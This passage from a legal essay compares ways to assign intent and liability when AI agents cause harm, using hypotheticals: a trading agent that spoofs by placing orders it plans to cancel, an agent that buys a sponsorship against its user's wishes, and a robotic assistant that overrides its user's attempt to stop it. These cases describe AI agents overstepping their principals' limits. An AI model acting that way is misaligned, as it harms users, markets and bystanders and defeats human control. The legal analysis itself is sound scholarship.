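| Predictive processing | Foresight | Risk scores, warnings and forecasts in its logs |
| Safety architecture | Care | Filters, tests, limits and requests for human approval |

A developer who rewarded a system for getting round copyright protection would have shown a specific intent to infringe. Telling a system to maximise users' attention "at all costs" would instead suggest recklessness or negligence. This approach also implies, rightly, it seems, that the wheat trader's firm did not intend to spoof, because it rewarded the agent for buying cheaply and not for making offers that disappeared.

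Foresight is a harder case. Suppose the agent's log contains thousands of forecasts that a large sell offer will lower the price by a cent and that the agent will cancel the offer before anyone accepts. Mukherjee and Chang would treat the developer as having constructive knowledge of whatever its system could predict, meaning that the developer ought to have known it. That is reasonable in a negligence claim, since the developer could have read the log. But spoofing requires intent, and nobody forms an intent from a forecast they haven't read.

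They also count what a model learned in training, so a developer who trains a model on data about a risk can't later claim ignorance of that risk. This goes too far, because large language models are trained on text about spoofing, arson, food poisoning and most other ways to cause harm. Their developers would count as foreseeing nearly every harm, and the test would no longer distinguish careless developers from careful ones.

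They assess care with a formula from an American judgment of 1947. A person is negligent for not taking a precaution if

B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of harm without it and L the size of the loss. Suppose one delegated task in 5,000 ends in an unwanted commitment, with an average loss of $10,000. The expected loss is $10,000 / 5,000 = $2 per task. If asking users to confirm payments would prevent these losses and cost each user an average of 20 cents' worth of time per task, the developer of an agent like Heyneman's should have built in that step. If confirmation prevented only one loss in twenty, because people approved requests without reading them, it would save just 10 cents and the formula would not require it.

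The same method could show that Ruth's assistant overrode her too readily. The maker might answer that nobody could have foreseen this combination of a habit, a teapot and a brother. But *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article on American negligence law, argues that a developer shouldn't be able to call a harm unforeseeable merely because it came about in a novel or obscure way. The maker could foresee that an arm that ignores its user's attempt to stop might injure somebody.

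The framework covers only fault, and Mukherjee and Chang accept that a claimant must still prove causation and damage. The framework also doesn't resolve the Davos contract case, because Heyneman can owe the money without having done anything wrong.

### Duties and punishments for the agent

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the law place duties directly on AI agents, about as many as it places on people, and require developers, at least where the stakes are high, to design agents that obey those duties. An agent would be loyal to its principal only within the law, so it would refuse an order to commit a crime. Current models can read statutes and judgments, whereas earlier writers assumed that programmers would have to translate each law into code. O'Keefe and colleagues expect future agents to look up the applicable law, keep up with changes to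 it and consult a lawyer in difficult cases.

Government is their best example of why this is needed. Making principals liable for what their agents do is a weak safeguard when the principal is an official with legal immunity. Human officials sometimes refuse unlawful orders, and a government that replaced them with obedient software would lose that protection.

An agent's own duty to follow the law gives courts a standard, even if the developer or deployer always has to pay when the agent breaks it. A court can ask whether the agent did something that would be illegal for a human, and then whether its developers took adequate steps to prevent this. The duty is also useful before any harm occurs, because a wheat-trading agent that followed the law would recognise its own plan as spoofing and drop it.

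However, the rule the agent has to follow contains the words "intent to cancel", so to obey it the agent must apply those words to itself. Its designers could tell it never to place an order that it is already set to cancel regardless of the price, which doesn't require anyone to decide whether it has a mind. This approach is less promising in the Davos case, because buying a sponsorship is legal and the agent's failure was that it disobeyed its user.

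Gabriel Hallevy went further in "The Criminal Liability of Artificial Intelligence Entities" (2010). He argued that criminal liability requires only a prohibited act and the state of mind that the offence specifies. Companies have no souls or moral feelings, yet courts convict them. In his view, an AI system that meets both requirements should be guilty too, alongside any person who shares the fault. Hallevy would adapt the penalties, for example by deleting the software or disabling it for a fixed period.

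On that view, the wheat trader could be guilty of spoofing even if everyone at the firm was innocent. Gervais and Nay object that nobody can deter or shame such a system, and that any financial penalty falls on its developer or deployer. It also isn't clear what a court would delete. If it deleted only the running agent, the firm could start a new copy the next morning. The same weights may run thousands of other agents, so deleting them could punish customers who had nothing to do with the wheat trades.

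Ryan Abbott and Alexander Sarch examined the idea more sympathetically in "Punishing Artificial Intelligence" (2019). They thought punishment could express condemnation on behalf of victims, and that owners would take more care if they could lose a valuable system. They also suggested that courts could look for the functions of an intention, such as adjusting conduct to make a result more likely. But they concluded that the drawbacks, including the need to give AI systems some legal personality, were too great when legislators could instead change the laws that apply to people. One option they discussed was making a named person responsible for each system.

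History supports their preference for a named person. Shruti Rajagopalan, in an article quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), argues that legal personality is neither necessary nor sufficient for governing AI agents. Companies, Hindu idols and rivers can all be legal persons, but each has human officeholders whom a court can find, question and replace. An AI agent may have no such officeholder. According to Legal Futures, the Law Commission thinks it isn't clear that any current AI system is advanced enough to warrant legal personality.

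### Whoever could best have prevented the harm

Another group of proposals is based on control rather than intent. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), Guido Calabresi argued that the law should place the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. This rule requires no inquiry into anyone's state of mind, and it gives the party who can make things safer a reason to do so. Legislators could apply it to each layer of an AI system. Gervais and Nay describe the layers: developers shape an agent's behaviour, integrators build it into a company's work, deployers choose its safeguards and who may use it, and users decide how far to rely on it.

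In the arm case, this points to the maker, which could have made the assistant stop whenever Ruth's signals changed sharply. Ruth couldn't do anything about it. In the Davos case, the answer depends on whether the agent had a spending cap. If it did and Heyneman left it off, he could have prevented the problem with one click. If it didn't, Shortwave could have added one for all its users at once.

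The trading case shows the limit of the idea. The exchange sees every order, so it may be better placed than the firm to notice offers that are repeatedly cancelled. That is a good reason to make the exchange monitor its market, but it would be absurd to convict it of spoofing, because being able to prevent something easily is not the same as deserving blame for it.

Criminal law can still use control if it makes failing to prevent something a separate offence. Since September 2025, a large organisation in the UK is guilty of failing to prevent fraud if an employee or other associated person commits fraud intending to benefit the organisation, unless it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud. An AI agent isn't a person who can commit fraud, so Parliament would have to extend the offence to cover the Law Commission's example of a system that lies to investors.

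The Law Commission proposes no new definition. It points out the gap in that example in a paper meant to help identify where the law most needs reform. There is a good case for leaving the mental elements as they are, since nobody then goes to prison because of a legal fiction. The drawback is that a company may be safer from prosecution if its employees read less of what its AI agents write.

### Who would be liable

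The table applies each approach to the three cases, on the assumption that nobody at the trading firm had any warning.

| Approach | Davos | Trading agent | Robotic arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present mental elements | Heyneman, if he authorised the deal or let it appear that he had | Probably nobody for spoofing | The maker, if the arm was defective |
| Ayres and Balkin | The same, and he can't plead ignorance | The firm, if it was careless | The maker, if its design was unreasonable |
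| Gervais and Nay | Heyneman, if his mandate was broad enough | The firm in a civil claim, but nobody criminally | The maker, through its design choices |
| Mukherjee and Chang | Perhaps Shortwave, for a missing safeguard | The firm or the developer in a civil claim, if it ignored the logs | The maker, if the assistant overrode Ruth too readily |
| O'Keefe and colleagues | As under present law | Whoever failed to make the agent follow the law | As under present law |
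| Hallevy | Nobody, since there was no crime | The agent | Nobody, unless carelessness is a crime |
| Control-based duties | Shortwave or Heyneman, depending on the product | The firm, for failing to prevent it | The maker |

The approaches mostly agree about the arm and differ most about trading. Much of that disagreement would disappear if the exchange warned the firm and a manager left the agent running because it made money. She would then know what the agent was going to do and be using it for that reason, which is close to what Coscia did with his decoys.

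### Fit, proof, evasion and fairness

Control-based duties and objective standards *fit existing law* well in tort, where courts already ask what a reasonable manufacturer would have done. The operational approach fits almost any area of law as a way of organising evidence. Hallevy's approach fits worst, because legislators would first have to give AI agents the legal capacity to stand trial.

*Proof* is difficult under any approach that depends on what a user asked for. Fortune (2026) describes a shopper who tells an agent to find a shirt but not buy it, and then finds a charge on her account. The retailer can show that the order came through her account, the agent's provider can show her instruction, and the payment service can show the charge. All these records may be accurate, but none links the charge to the task. The AI AGENT Act, which Senator Mark Warner introduced in July 2026, defines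 a "custodial user agent" authorised to act for a user. It helps to know whom an agent acts for, but the shopper also needs a record of the limits she set, in a form that the retailer's system can check. Control-based duties require less of this proof because a court can tell from the product whether it had a spending cap.

Companies could *evade* the mental elements in current law by not looking at what their agents do. They could avoid liability under Hallevy's approach by letting a worthless copy of an agent take the blame, and obstruct the operational approach by keeping no logs. Gervais and Nay, much like Yao, would let courts draw conclusions against a defendant who controls a system but can't reconstruct what it did. Objective standards are harder to avoid, because a firm that never looks at its agent's orders is careless.

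*Fairness to the accused* supports the opposite conclusion. The present mental elements protect defendants best, and replacing them with a reasonableness test protects them least. Adverse inferences are much more acceptable when the penalty is compensation than when it is prison, where the prosecution should have to prove its case. A failure-to-prevent offence is a tolerable compromise if it applies to companies, carries a fine and allows a defence of reasonable precautions.

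No approach does best on every test, but they can be combined. A prosecutor could use the wheat trader's reward settings and logs as evidence, but would still have to prove that a person intended to spoof. If the prosecution failed, a regulator could fine the firm for inadequate precautions, and traders who lost money could sue it for carelessness where the law gives them a claim.

### One definition for contract, tort and crime?

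If legislators adopted contract law's test everywhere, an agent would count as intending whatever a reasonable observer would take it to intend. Other traders react to the wheat trader's sell offers because the offers look genuine. Under this definition, the agent intended to sell, and nobody could commit spoofing, because spoofing works only if the trader's apparent intention differs from the real one.

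Using the criminal test everywhere would be no better. If a contract required a person to have the deal as a "conscious object", a hotel's agent could not place a binding order for towels while the hotel's manager was asleep, and suppliers would have to find out what the manager was thinking before filling an order.

If criminal law borrowed tort's test of substantial certainty, courts would convict firms that run honest trading agents, because such an agent is substantially certain that it will cancel many of its orders. The test would also not help Ruth's brother, because neither Ruth nor the maker was substantially certain that the tea would scald him.

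Gervais and Nay regard this variation between fields as an advantage, since intent serves a different purpose in each. A statute could still define intent as an aim in all three, but for each rule it would have to specify whose aim counts, whether appearance or foresight can replace it, and who is responsible for it.
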